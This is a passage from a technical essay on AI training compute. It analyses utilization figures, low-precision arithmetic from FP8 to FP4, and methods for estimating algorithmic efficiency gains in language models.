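Only 9 of the 17.6 points come from changes that don't alter the training recipe. The model changes let each layer compute two of its parts in parallel and limit how far back each token can attend, and either could change the required FLOPs. The team found comparable losses in tests on a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model, but a loss difference too small to notice on a graph can still correspond to a sizeable difference in compute. The comparison also depends on batch size. Megatron-LM reached 53.0 percent utilization with the tripled batch, so the improvement at equal batch size was 1.23-fold, compared with 1.37-fold from the first row to the last.

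Uneven load slows training because every step lasts as long as its slowest part. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5 percent of their machines were substantially slower than the rest, and removing some that took 10 percent longer to do the same calculation raised MFU by about 0.7 percent. The model can also cause uneven load. In a pipeline, the first stage also turns tokens into numbers and the last also computes the output and the loss, so Meta removed one layer from each of those stages when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

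When one chip fails, the whole run stops, since the others can't continue without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, and attributes 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training, and ByteDance reports the same for a run of several weeks with over 100 restarts.

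MFU figures usually cover only the time a run spends training. A cluster with an MFU of 41 percent that trains for 90 percent of the elapsed time averages 37 percent over the whole period. With the same downtime, the hypothetical run from the first section, which needed 1,000 hours, would occupy its chips for about 1,110 hours and cost 11 percent more.

### Reported utilization from 2019 to 2026

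Published utilization figures need conversion before they can be compared. Megatron-LM's often-quoted 30 percent from 2019 describes a single V100. The 512-chip run by Shoeybi and colleagues sustained 15.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 23 percent of peak, and if that count includes the run's recomputation, its MFU was about 17 percent. Narayanan and colleagues report 52 percent for a trillion-parameter model, but their formula counts a repeated forward pass, so the 52 percent is an HFU and the MFU is about 39 percent. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports 126 trillion FLOP/s per A100, or 40 percent of peak. Its reported step time of 60.1 seconds implies an MFU of about 30 percent, so the 40 percent evidently includes recomputation too.

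*MLSYSIM* (2026) quotes both measures of utilization for Google's PaLM. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates utilization for Meta's first LLaMA from its training speed. Meta reports 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in 8-bit arithmetic for Llama 4 Behemoth. The most recent figures come from *EngGPT2* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Year | Run or test | Chips | Number format | MFU | Figure as reported |
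|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters | 512 V100 | 16-bit | 17–23% | 15.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total |
| 2021 | Megatron-LM, 1 trillion | 3,072 A100 | 16-bit | about 39% | 52% (HFU) |
| 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | about 30% | 126 trillion FLOP/s per chip |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | 46.2% (MFU), 57.8% (HFU) |
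| 2023 | LLaMA, 65 billion | 2,048 A100 | 16-bit | 49% | 380 tokens per second per chip |
| 2024 | MegaScale, 175 billion | 12,288 A100-generation | 16-bit | 55% | 55.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 8,192 H100 | 16-bit | 43% | 43% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 41% | 41%, or 38% on long texts |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | about 32,000 GPUs | 8-bit | 20% or 39% | 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip |
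| 2026 | EngGPT2 | up to 512 GPUs | – | 21% | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| 2026 | Beam | B300 | 16-bit peak | 21% | 21% steady, 18% with restart warm-up |

Llama 4 has two values because utilization depends on which peak is used. If the chips were H100s, 390 trillion operations per second per chip is 39 percent of the 16-bit peak and 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. Only the 39 percent figure can be compared with the 16-bit rows as a measure of useful speed, while the 20 percent figure shows how busy the 8-bit circuits were. The gap between such figures widens with 4-bit training, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that utilization calculated against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100 percent.

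The MegaScale row reports a speed test on a standard model size. The result probably includes the two model changes, since the full system reached the same 65.3 percent on 256 chips in both sets of measurements. EngGPT2's 21 percent is an average over a 23-day phase, so it isn't directly comparable with Beam's steady rate. EngGPT2's utilization was lower in later phases of training, averaging about 8 percent in mid-training, on 64 GPUs, and staying well below 10 percent in post-training.

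Tools may measure utilization differently on Google's TPUs than on GPUs. *CCL-Bench 1.0* estimates the FLOPs of a GPU run from the model's architecture. For a TPU run, it adds up the FLOPs that the profiler recorded and divides by the time those operations were active. This leaves out idle gaps and makes utilization look higher.

### Newer software on the same chips

Successive runs in the table differ in chip, cluster and model, so they can't show what software alone achieved. The closest thing to a controlled series involves a model of 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s in NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer. Narayanan and colleagues timed two configurations on it in 2021, the Megatron-Turing team reported its own step times in January 2022, and *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* followed in May 2022. Converting each result to MFU and to the time needed for 300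 billion tokens gives:

| Software | Texts per batch | MFU | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-3 without tensor or pipeline parallelism, 2021 | 2,240 | 12% | 140 |
| All three methods combined, 2021 | 2,240 | 38% | 42 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG's training system, 2022 | 1,920 | 30% | 53 |
| All three methods, with much less recomputation, 2022 | 2,240 | 54% | 30 |

The same number of the same chips was 4.7 times as productive in the best configuration as in the worst, but only 1.4 times as productive as in the better 2021 configuration. The third row also shows that a system built for an actual model can be slower than an earlier speed test.

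Utilization on the H100 rose similarly after its launch. Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports tests across more than 2,000 H100s. For a model of GPT-3's size in 16-bit arithmetic, MFU rose from 34 percent in January 2024 to 54 percent in December, and throughput rose by 57 percent without any change in hardware. In 8-bit arithmetic, measured against that format's higher peak, MFU rose from 29.5 to 39.5 percent, a gain of about a third.

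MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, times how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Wccftech relays NVIDIA's claim that, in the June 2024 round, software had made the H100 another 27 percent faster. Later rounds are harder to interpret. NVIDIA reports that 512 GB300 chips trained Llama 3.1 405B 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200s had in the previous round, but both the chip and the software had changed. Even a gain on the same chip may not be a gain in u, because NVIDIA credits some of its improvement on existing Blackwell chips to training in a 4-bit format, which raises the chip's peak throughput.

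The same caution applies to NVIDIA's figures for the GB300 outside MLPerf. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, training throughput per chip rose from 1,088 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s between November 2025 and June 2026. This 1.5-fold gain in seven months is close to the H100's gain in 2024, but some of it counts toward P if the later test used a narrower format.

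### Does this work have a ceiling?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that gains of this kind can't keep compounding, because utilization can't exceed 100 percent and a number format can't use less than one bit. He also thinks that much of the work only recovers lost utilization, because faster chips and larger clusters keep pushing it back down. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his numbers are guesses. He suggests that optimizing a fixed setup might yield a 20-fold gain over a hasty first implementation, or perhaps threefold if the comparison starts many months later.

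A commenter on the post put the gain in utilization at about twofold, citing figures for five training systems: 30 percent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 for PaLM, 38 to 43 for Llama 3.1, 55 for MegaScale and 39 for Llama 4. The sources for these figures broadly support them, but the Megatron-LM figure is for one chip, the 43 percent for Llama 3.1 is for 8,192 chips rather than the 16,000 the comment gives, and the Llama 4 figure has been converted to a share of the 16-bit peak. Utilization rose between 2.4-fold and 3.2-fold from Megatron-LM's 512-chip run in 2019 to MegaScale. Nearly all of that rise had happened by 2022, when a 530-billion-parameter test on Selene reached 54 percent.

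Byrnes guesses how much faster one setup becomes as engineers work on it, with the chips and the model held fixed. The commenter's estimate instead compares different systems from 2019 to 2025, a period in which chips became faster and clusters larger. Byrnes makes this distinction in the revised version of his post, where he accepts that utilization stays roughly level from one frontier run to the next.

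For a fixed setup, the measurements support something like his threefold figure better than the 20-fold one. A 20-fold gain in u alone that ended at 55 percent would have to start below 3 percent, and even the poor ZeRO-3 configuration started at 12 percent. Byrnes includes number formats in his estimate, so a move to 8-bit arithmetic could account for a factor of two, but u would still have to rise tenfold. A threefold gain is more achievable. On SemiAnalysis's figures, a developer who trained in 16-bit arithmetic in January 2024 and in 8-bit in December would have gone from about 336 to 782 trillion FLOP/s per H100, a 2.3-fold gain.

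The claim that engineers are mostly offsetting new difficulties is also well supported. With Megatron-LM, Jiang and colleagues measured an MFU of 53.0 percent on 256 chips and 41.2 percent on 12,288. MegaScale raised the larger cluster's MFU to 55.2 percent, so nearly all of the improvement went to offsetting the loss from using 48 times as many chips. (The batch was also eight times larger, which helped.) New chips can lower utilization as much as larger clusters do, because a faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner but still has to wait for memory and the network. A model of GPT-3's size reached 51 percent on A100s in 2022, only 34 percent on H100s in January 2024, and 54 percent by the end of that year.

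As with the rewritten attention kernels, much of the software progress is hidden when utilization stays level. An estimate that multiplies the number of chips by their peak throughput and a constant utilization u already includes that progress in compute growth, so counting restored utilization as algorithmic progress would count it twice. Changes in u itself have had a modest effect on the cost of training. From the 512-chip run of 2019 to Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips in 2024, u rose 12 to 19 percent a year, while price-performance that doubles every two years grows 41 percent a year.

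How much utilization can still improve depends on the run. If 75 percent is about the most a developer can hope for, Llama 3.1's 41 percent could rise by a factor of 1.8 and Beam's 21 percent by a factor of 3.6. Some chips can't reach their specified peak even in ideal conditions. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's L40S ran at about 270 trillion FLOP/s, three quarters of the advertised 362 trillion, while an RTX 4090 slightly exceeded its specification. Low utilization can also be worth accepting. Mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Behemoth have to send tokens from chip to chip, which lowers u, but the design can lower F by more.

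## Lower-precision arithmetic: more operations per second, each carrying fewer bits

A shorter number format raises a chip's peak rate, whereas better software brings the chip closer to its existing peak. The chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones, but it has to round them more coarsely, and the rounding errors can make training less effective. Switching to a shorter format can therefore raise both FLOP/s and the number of FLOPs training requires.

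### Exponent, mantissa and peak rate

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits give the power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits multiplied by that power. Extra exponent bits widen the range of magnitudes a format can represent, and extra mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
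|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 moves three of them from the mantissa to the exponent to cover the same range as FP32. FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

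Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak operations per second because its wires and registers deliver a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, enough for twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Multiplier circuits for shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit in the same area. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the H100's 16-bit peak at about 15 times its FP32 peak, far more than the doubling expected from halving the bits. Much of the difference comes from the tensor cores, whose instructions handle whole blocks of a matrix at once.

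NVIDIA's specifications give these dense peaks, in trillions of operations per second:

| Format | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose units | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 |
| TF32 (a shortened FP32), tensor cores | – | 156 | 495 | 1,125 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 125 (FP16 only) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| FP8, tensor cores | – | – | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| FP4, tensor cores | – | – | – | 9,000 |

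Peak throughput rose 72-fold from the V100 at 16 bits to the B200 at 4 bits. Faster chips account for a factor of 18 and the shorter format for a factor of 4, with throughput doubling each time the number of bits is halved. Chip designers choose this ratio, however, and it can vary. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's study of 4-bit training, lists FP4 at twice the FP8 rate on the GB200 but three times on the GB300.

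### One step of mixed-precision training

Developers use mixed precision, in which the large matrix multiplications take lower-precision numbers as inputs and the rest of the calculation uses higher-precision ones.

The software stores a master copy of every parameter in FP32, because a single update is usually tiny. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and each step should add 0.001. In BF16 the next number above 1 is 1.0078, so the result rounds back to 1 every time. In FP32, a thousand steps bring the parameter to 2.

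At each layer, the software makes low-precision copies of the parameters and the layer's inputs. The tensor cores multiply these copies but add the products in FP32, and the layer's output is in BF16 or FP32. The two multiplications of the backward pass work the same way. The software accumulates the gradients in FP32 and updates the master copy of the parameters. In NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe, the embeddings, the softmax and the attention scores also stay in 16 or 32 bits.

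Short formats have a narrow range, so the software rescales numbers before it converts them. With FP16, the usual method is loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a factor such as 1,024 before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 1,024 times larger and keeps small ones from rounding to zero. It then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. If a gradient exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. Training in BF16 rarely needs loss scaling because the format has a wider range.

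FP8 and FP4 need a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats, which differ mainly in these factors. MXFP4 has one factor for every 32 numbers, and the factor must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16 numbers, stored in FP8, and an additional FP32 factor for the whole matrix.

For example, take a block that contains 0.9 and whose largest number is 13. The largest number FP4 can represent is 6, so the ideal factor is 13/6, or about 2.17. If we ignore the factor for the whole matrix, NVFP4 can store 2.25. Dividing by 2.25 and rounding turns 13 into 6, which represents 13.5, and 0.9 into 0.5, which represents 1.125. MXFP4 has to round the factor up to 4, so 13 becomes 3, which represents 12, and 0.9 becomes 0.

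NVIDIA's recipe also includes four techniques to limit the damage from rounding:

- Stochastic rounding of gradients. A value of 2.2 rounds to 2 with 80 percent probability and to 3 with 20 percent, so the average is right. Rounding to the nearest number would give 2 every time.
- Random Hadamard transforms, which mix neighbouring numbers to spread out extreme values. Mixing the pair 8 and 0 gives 5.7 and 5.7. Both inputs to a multiplication get the same transform, which cancels in the product.
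- One scaling factor per 16 × 16 square of parameters, so that the forward and backward passes, which read the matrix in different directions, use identical rounded values.
- Higher precision for about 15 percent of the layers, mostly at the end of the network.

In NVIDIA's tests on a 12-billion-parameter model, removing any one of the first three raised the loss, as did keeping fewer layers in higher precision. Which layers need higher precision can also depend on their type. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. NVIDIA ran one type of layer in 8 bits because too many of its values had rounded to zero in 4-bit tests on smaller models.

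### An early scaling law for precision

If rounding raises the loss, a developer who wants the original loss back has to train a larger model or use more data, and either way required FLOPs go up. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict by how much. They propose that training in low precision works like training a smaller model in high precision:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−b/γ))³

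where N_eff is the effective number of parameters, b is the number of bits and γ measures sensitivity to rounding. The bracket is cubed because it applies once to the parameters, once to the values passing between layers and once to attention. (The full version gives each its own γ.) N_eff then replaces N in the Chinchilla formula for the loss:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

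Their cost model assumes that a chip's speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits. It therefore weights each FLOP by its bit length, as some export-control measures do. Together, the two assumptions separate the effects on required FLOPs and on throughput. If only a share s of the parameters is effective, a developer who can choose model size and data freely needs 1/s times as many FLOPs to reach a given loss, and each FLOP takes b/16 as long as in 16-bit arithmetic. With the fitted constants of Kumar and colleagues, this gives:

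| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Required FLOPs | Operations per second | Cost of reaching the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 74% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 19% | 5.2 | 4 | 1.30 |

The last three columns are relative to 16-bit training. Kumar and colleagues report that training takes the least hardware time at 7 to 8 bits. Training at 4 bits would take more time than at 16, because the extra arithmetic outweighs the extra speed. If the developer fixes the model size, the best number of bits rises slowly with the amount of data.

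These numbers come from 465 small training runs, which mostly used models of 30 to 220 million parameters and at most 26 billion tokens, with checks on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The runs simulated integer rounding only in the forward pass, whereas real low-precision training also rounds in the backward pass. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the architecture and data, and that changes to the architecture can close much of the gap.

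Later work revised the result within months. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fitted low-precision floating-point runs poorly and replaced the single bit count with separate terms for exponent and mantissa. *QuEST* (2025) lowered the best precision to about 4 bits with a better training method. The constant γ therefore depends on the training method as well as the format, and the optimum of 7 to 8 bits applied to the methods of 2024. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the idea of an effective parameter count, applying it to models in which only the weights are rounded. Such models take fewer resources to run but are no faster to train, because the multiplications stay in high precision.

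### What FP8 gains in practice

Suppose a developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic at an MFU of 40 percent, and matrix multiplications take 70 percent of each step. Moving all of them to FP8 doubles the peak and halves their time, so by Amdahl's law the step runs 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 1.54 times as fast. Suppose also that coarser rounding raises required FLOPs by 5 percent. For the invented run of 9 × 10^23 FLOPs on 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each:

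| | 16-bit | FP8 | FP8 with 5% more FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required FLOPs | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 | 9.45 × 10^23 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| MFU against that peak | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| Time | 625 hours | 406 hours | 427 hours |
| Bill | $1.25 million | $0.81 million | $0.85 million |
| Gain | – | 1.54 | 1.47 |

MFU falls from 40 to 31 percent only because the peak doubled while the useful rate rose 1.54-fold.

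Most measured speedups are smaller. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports throughput gains over BF16 of 34 to 40 percent for models of 8 billion parameters and 15 to 18 percent at 1.5 billion. By Amdahl's law, these gains are equivalent to halving the time of 51 to 57 percent of each training step for the larger models and about 30 percent for the smaller ones. The smaller models have smaller matrices, so other operations take a greater share of the time. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found that FP8 cut training time by 7 to 22 percent on Qwen2.5 models, with little change in benchmark scores. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that FP8 improved the MFU of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, by 15 percent over BF16. That figure must use the same peak throughput for both formats, since a 15 percent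 improvement against a doubled peak would mean a 2.3-fold speedup, more than FP8 arithmetic can provide.

FP8 can also fail late in a run. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the team training this family of open models switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Throughput rose by 26 percent, and the loss at first rose by only about 0.01. After roughly 300 billion more tokens, the loss rose substantially and the team went back to its earlier format. The team later made FP8 training more stable by reordering the normalisation steps in the network, which changed the model rather than the chip.

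### What FP4 costs in extra training

Published 4-bit runs are now much larger than those in the 2024 experiments, and their losses are within about 1.5 percent of those from higher-precision training. A gap that small still matters because, under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, closing a relative gap g takes (1 + g)^20 times the compute. Closing a 1 percent gap therefore takes about 22 percent more compute.

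An experiment in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* tests this conversion directly. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each of the two 4-bit formats. The final loss was about 1.5 percent higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. To match NVFP4's loss, MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens, and so 36 percent more FLOPs. The power law predicts 22 percent, so its estimates are probably too low for models of fixed size.

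Other results come from models of very different sizes. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) covers small models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's largest 4-bit run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of several recipes. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compares ten low-precision variants on one model. The last column of the table below applies the power law to the reported gaps.

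| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Loss gap | Extra compute implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% | about 35% |
| Same, second model | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% | about 35% |
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* | 1.3 billion | 60 billion | BF16 | 0.59% | 12% |
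| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% on average | under 8% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | under 27% |
| Same, second model | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | under 18% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53% | 19% to 250% |

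The smallest gap comes from the weakest comparison. NVIDIA had no full BF16 run of Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it branched off from the 4-bit run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The branches quickly recover much of the lost quality. But because they start from parameters already shaped by trillions of tokens of 4-bit training, they can't show how good the model would have been if trained in BF16 from the start.

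The 4-bit and FP8 models differ less in benchmark scores than in loss. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 version scored 62.62 percent. On coding tests the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 and the FP8 model 59.5, a gap that NVIDIA suspects is partly noise. An analyst who defines required FLOPs by a benchmark score could therefore find that 4-bit training needs almost no extra FLOPs, while one who uses the loss would find that it needs substantially more.

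Short tests can also mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on. With every layer in 4 bits, their own recipe diverged on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, but keeping the last 15 percent of the network in BF16 prevented this. Some side effects build up slowly, such as gradients of exactly zero, which 7 percent of Nemotron 3 Super's parameters had by the end of training. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and switching back to BF16 removed the excess.

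Whether FP4 beats FP8 depends heavily on this extra training. In the example above, if 15 percent of the matrix time stays in 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast, as the B200's peak rates allow, the step runs 1.81 times as fast as in 16-bit arithmetic. If the extra training raises the required FLOPs by 35 percent, the net speedup is 1.34, less than the 1.47 from FP8. If it raises them by 8 percent, the net speedup is 1.67. Developers can reduce the penalty by switching to higher precision for the last part of training, as NVIDIA recommends when the loss is critical, but that part then runs more slowly.

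### Dividing the credit

The 1.47-fold gain in the FP8 example required both a chip with FP8 circuits and a training method that stays stable in FP8. Most trend estimates have to assign such a gain to either hardware or algorithms, and there is a reasonable case for each.

The argument for crediting these gains to hardware is that a low-precision recipe saves no time unless the chip supports the format. Kumar and colleagues point out that the chip maker determines which formats a chip can multiply at full speed. They simulated low precision on H100s, so they could study its effect on loss but saved no compute. Similarly, an FP8 recipe doesn't speed up arithmetic on an A100, which has no FP8 circuits. Epoch AI accordingly counts gains from shorter formats as improvements in hardware performance. On the average chip in its data, 16-bit tensor arithmetic ran about eight times as fast as FP32,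 a gain that would take nearly seven years at Epoch's estimated doubling time of 2.3 years.

A fast format is of little use if the model trains badly in it. The Apertus team had to give up the 26 percent gain from FP8 although its hardware supported the format. In the comparison of 4-bit variants, adding a Hadamard transform to one MXFP4 recipe cut its loss gap from 6.53 to 2.11 percent without changing the format. Under the power law, that lowers required FLOPs by a factor of about 2.3. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) classes mixed-precision training as one of the algorithmic improvements behind DeepSeek-V3. The model's final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. FP8's higher peak throughput can explain at most a factor of two of that elevenfold difference, so other factors must account for most of it.

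Neither side can claim the gain alone, as the four possible combinations show:

| | No stable FP8 recipe | Stable FP8 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chip without FP8 circuits | 1 | 1 |
| Chip with FP8 circuits | 1 | 1.47 |

Whichever ingredient is added second appears to produce the whole 1.47-fold gain, so crediting each with that amount would count it twice. Splitting the gain equally would give each a factor of 1.21, but the measurements provide no basis for an equal split. The lower-left cell may also be above 1 in practice, since a simple recipe can be good enough for a short run. In that case, more of the gain would be attributable to the chip.

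Chip gains and recipe gains also overlap more than the table shows. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have the same peak throughput on the GB200, but NVFP4 needed far fewer tokens to reach the same loss, so a decision by chip designers reduced the FLOPs required. Stochastic rounding began as a training technique, and Blackwell chips now have an instruction for it. NVIDIA designs the chips and also produced several of the 4-bit recipes, so it is hard to separate the two even by who did the work.

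A joint entry avoids dividing the gain arbitrarily by recording it once, as a change of number format, and listing its effect on each term of the cost identity. In the FP8 example, the peak doubled, utilization fell to 0.77 of its former value and required FLOPs rose by 5 percent, for a net gain of 2 × 0.77 / 1.05 = 1.47. The entry doesn't settle who deserves the credit or how to project the gain. A steady trend would soon reach the one-bit limit that Byrnes points out, since going from 16 bits to 4 has already used two of the four possible halvings.

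## Measuring the fall in required FLOPs

Required FLOPs (F) are the hardest term in the cost identity to track over time. A specification sheet gives a chip's peak rate, and a count of tokens per second gives utilization, but measuring a fall in F requires comparing two recipes at the same model quality. Researchers express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an innovation's effect without using it. If the old recipe needs 10^21 FLOPs to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^20, the gain is 4. Published estimates come from retraining networks to an old target, fitting a formula to hundreds of published results, and removing innovations from a modern model to see how much worse it trains.

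### Retraining to an old target

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of ImageNet photographs. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one matched that figure, and calculated

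FLOPs = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the training set. The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer FLOPs than AlexNet, so F had halved about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer epochs and half as many FLOPs per epoch. An earlier network, GoogleNet, used 2.6 times as many FLOPs per epoch as AlexNet but still came out 4.3 times more efficient, because it learned in far fewer passes.

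The 44-fold figure depends heavily on small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain if its training had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

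The calculation doesn't include training time or cost. Hernandez and Brown use a harder target, 92.9 percent accuracy, to show how much this omits. The FLOPs needed to reach it had fallen 10-fold, while the cost had fallen 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, among the best entries in DawnBench, a public contest. The two figures cover different periods, but a 10-fold fall in F would still leave a factor of about 18 to be explained by faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and better utilization.

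### A scaling law with a time term

Retraining measures the fall for only one performance target at a time, and it takes a lot of compute for large models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* instead fitted a scaling law to published image classifiers, and attributed roughly 45 percent of their progress to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to larger datasets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each had a known parameter count, number of training tokens, publication date and test loss on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank collection.

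Their starting point is the Chinchilla formula, with effective parameters and effective data in place of the real ones:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β + E

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The paper's fits mostly leave out E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add. In the preferred fit they sum to about 0.99 a year, so after one year a model with the same N and D performs as if it had e^0.99, or about 2.7, times the compute. F therefore halves every 8.4 months, which the paper rounds to 8, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

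The time term is a residual that covers everything that lowered the loss over the years apart from larger models and more tokens, including better training text, longer contexts and more careful tuning. It doesn't capture speed, because the formula uses only N, D, the date and the loss. The paper's introduction lists FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic progress, but a model trained with FlashAttention has the same N, D and loss as one trained without it. If the developer uses the time saved to train on more tokens, the improvement counts as compute. It counts as algorithmic progress only if faster attention leads the developer to train on longer texts and doing so lowers the loss.

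Compute also grew over these eleven years, which makes its effect hard to separate from the effect of time. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Several let the exponents α and β vary, which would make the gain depend on the scale of training. These versions predicted held-out models nearly as well as the preferred one. It is therefore unclear from the data whether new recipes shift the whole curve or make it steeper.

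The formula also assumes that all models of a given date are equally efficient. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out in 2025 that this biases the estimate if recipe quality and compute are correlated within a year. If the laboratories with the best recipes also run the largest training runs, the fit attributes some of the improvement from their recipes to compute. It then overstates the effect of compute and understates how much compute each year's better recipes save, so the estimated progress is too slow. The estimate is too fast if the best recipes belong to developers with little compute. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A ninefold slowdown would lengthen the halving time from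 eight months to six years.

Epoch AI also attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to compute and data, and 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms. It uses Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In the FP8 example, this method would split the 1.47-fold gain equally between the chip and the recipe. Shapley values provide a rule for dividing a joint gain, but any bias in the fitted formula carries over into the shares.

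### Removing innovations one at a time

Neither method shows which innovations lowered F. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them experimentally. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. For each variant, they replaced one component with an older version and retuned the learning rate, then compared the FLOPs each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak, typically giving the right token a probability of about 0.5 percent, but 5.3 was the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

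| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising each layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87 |
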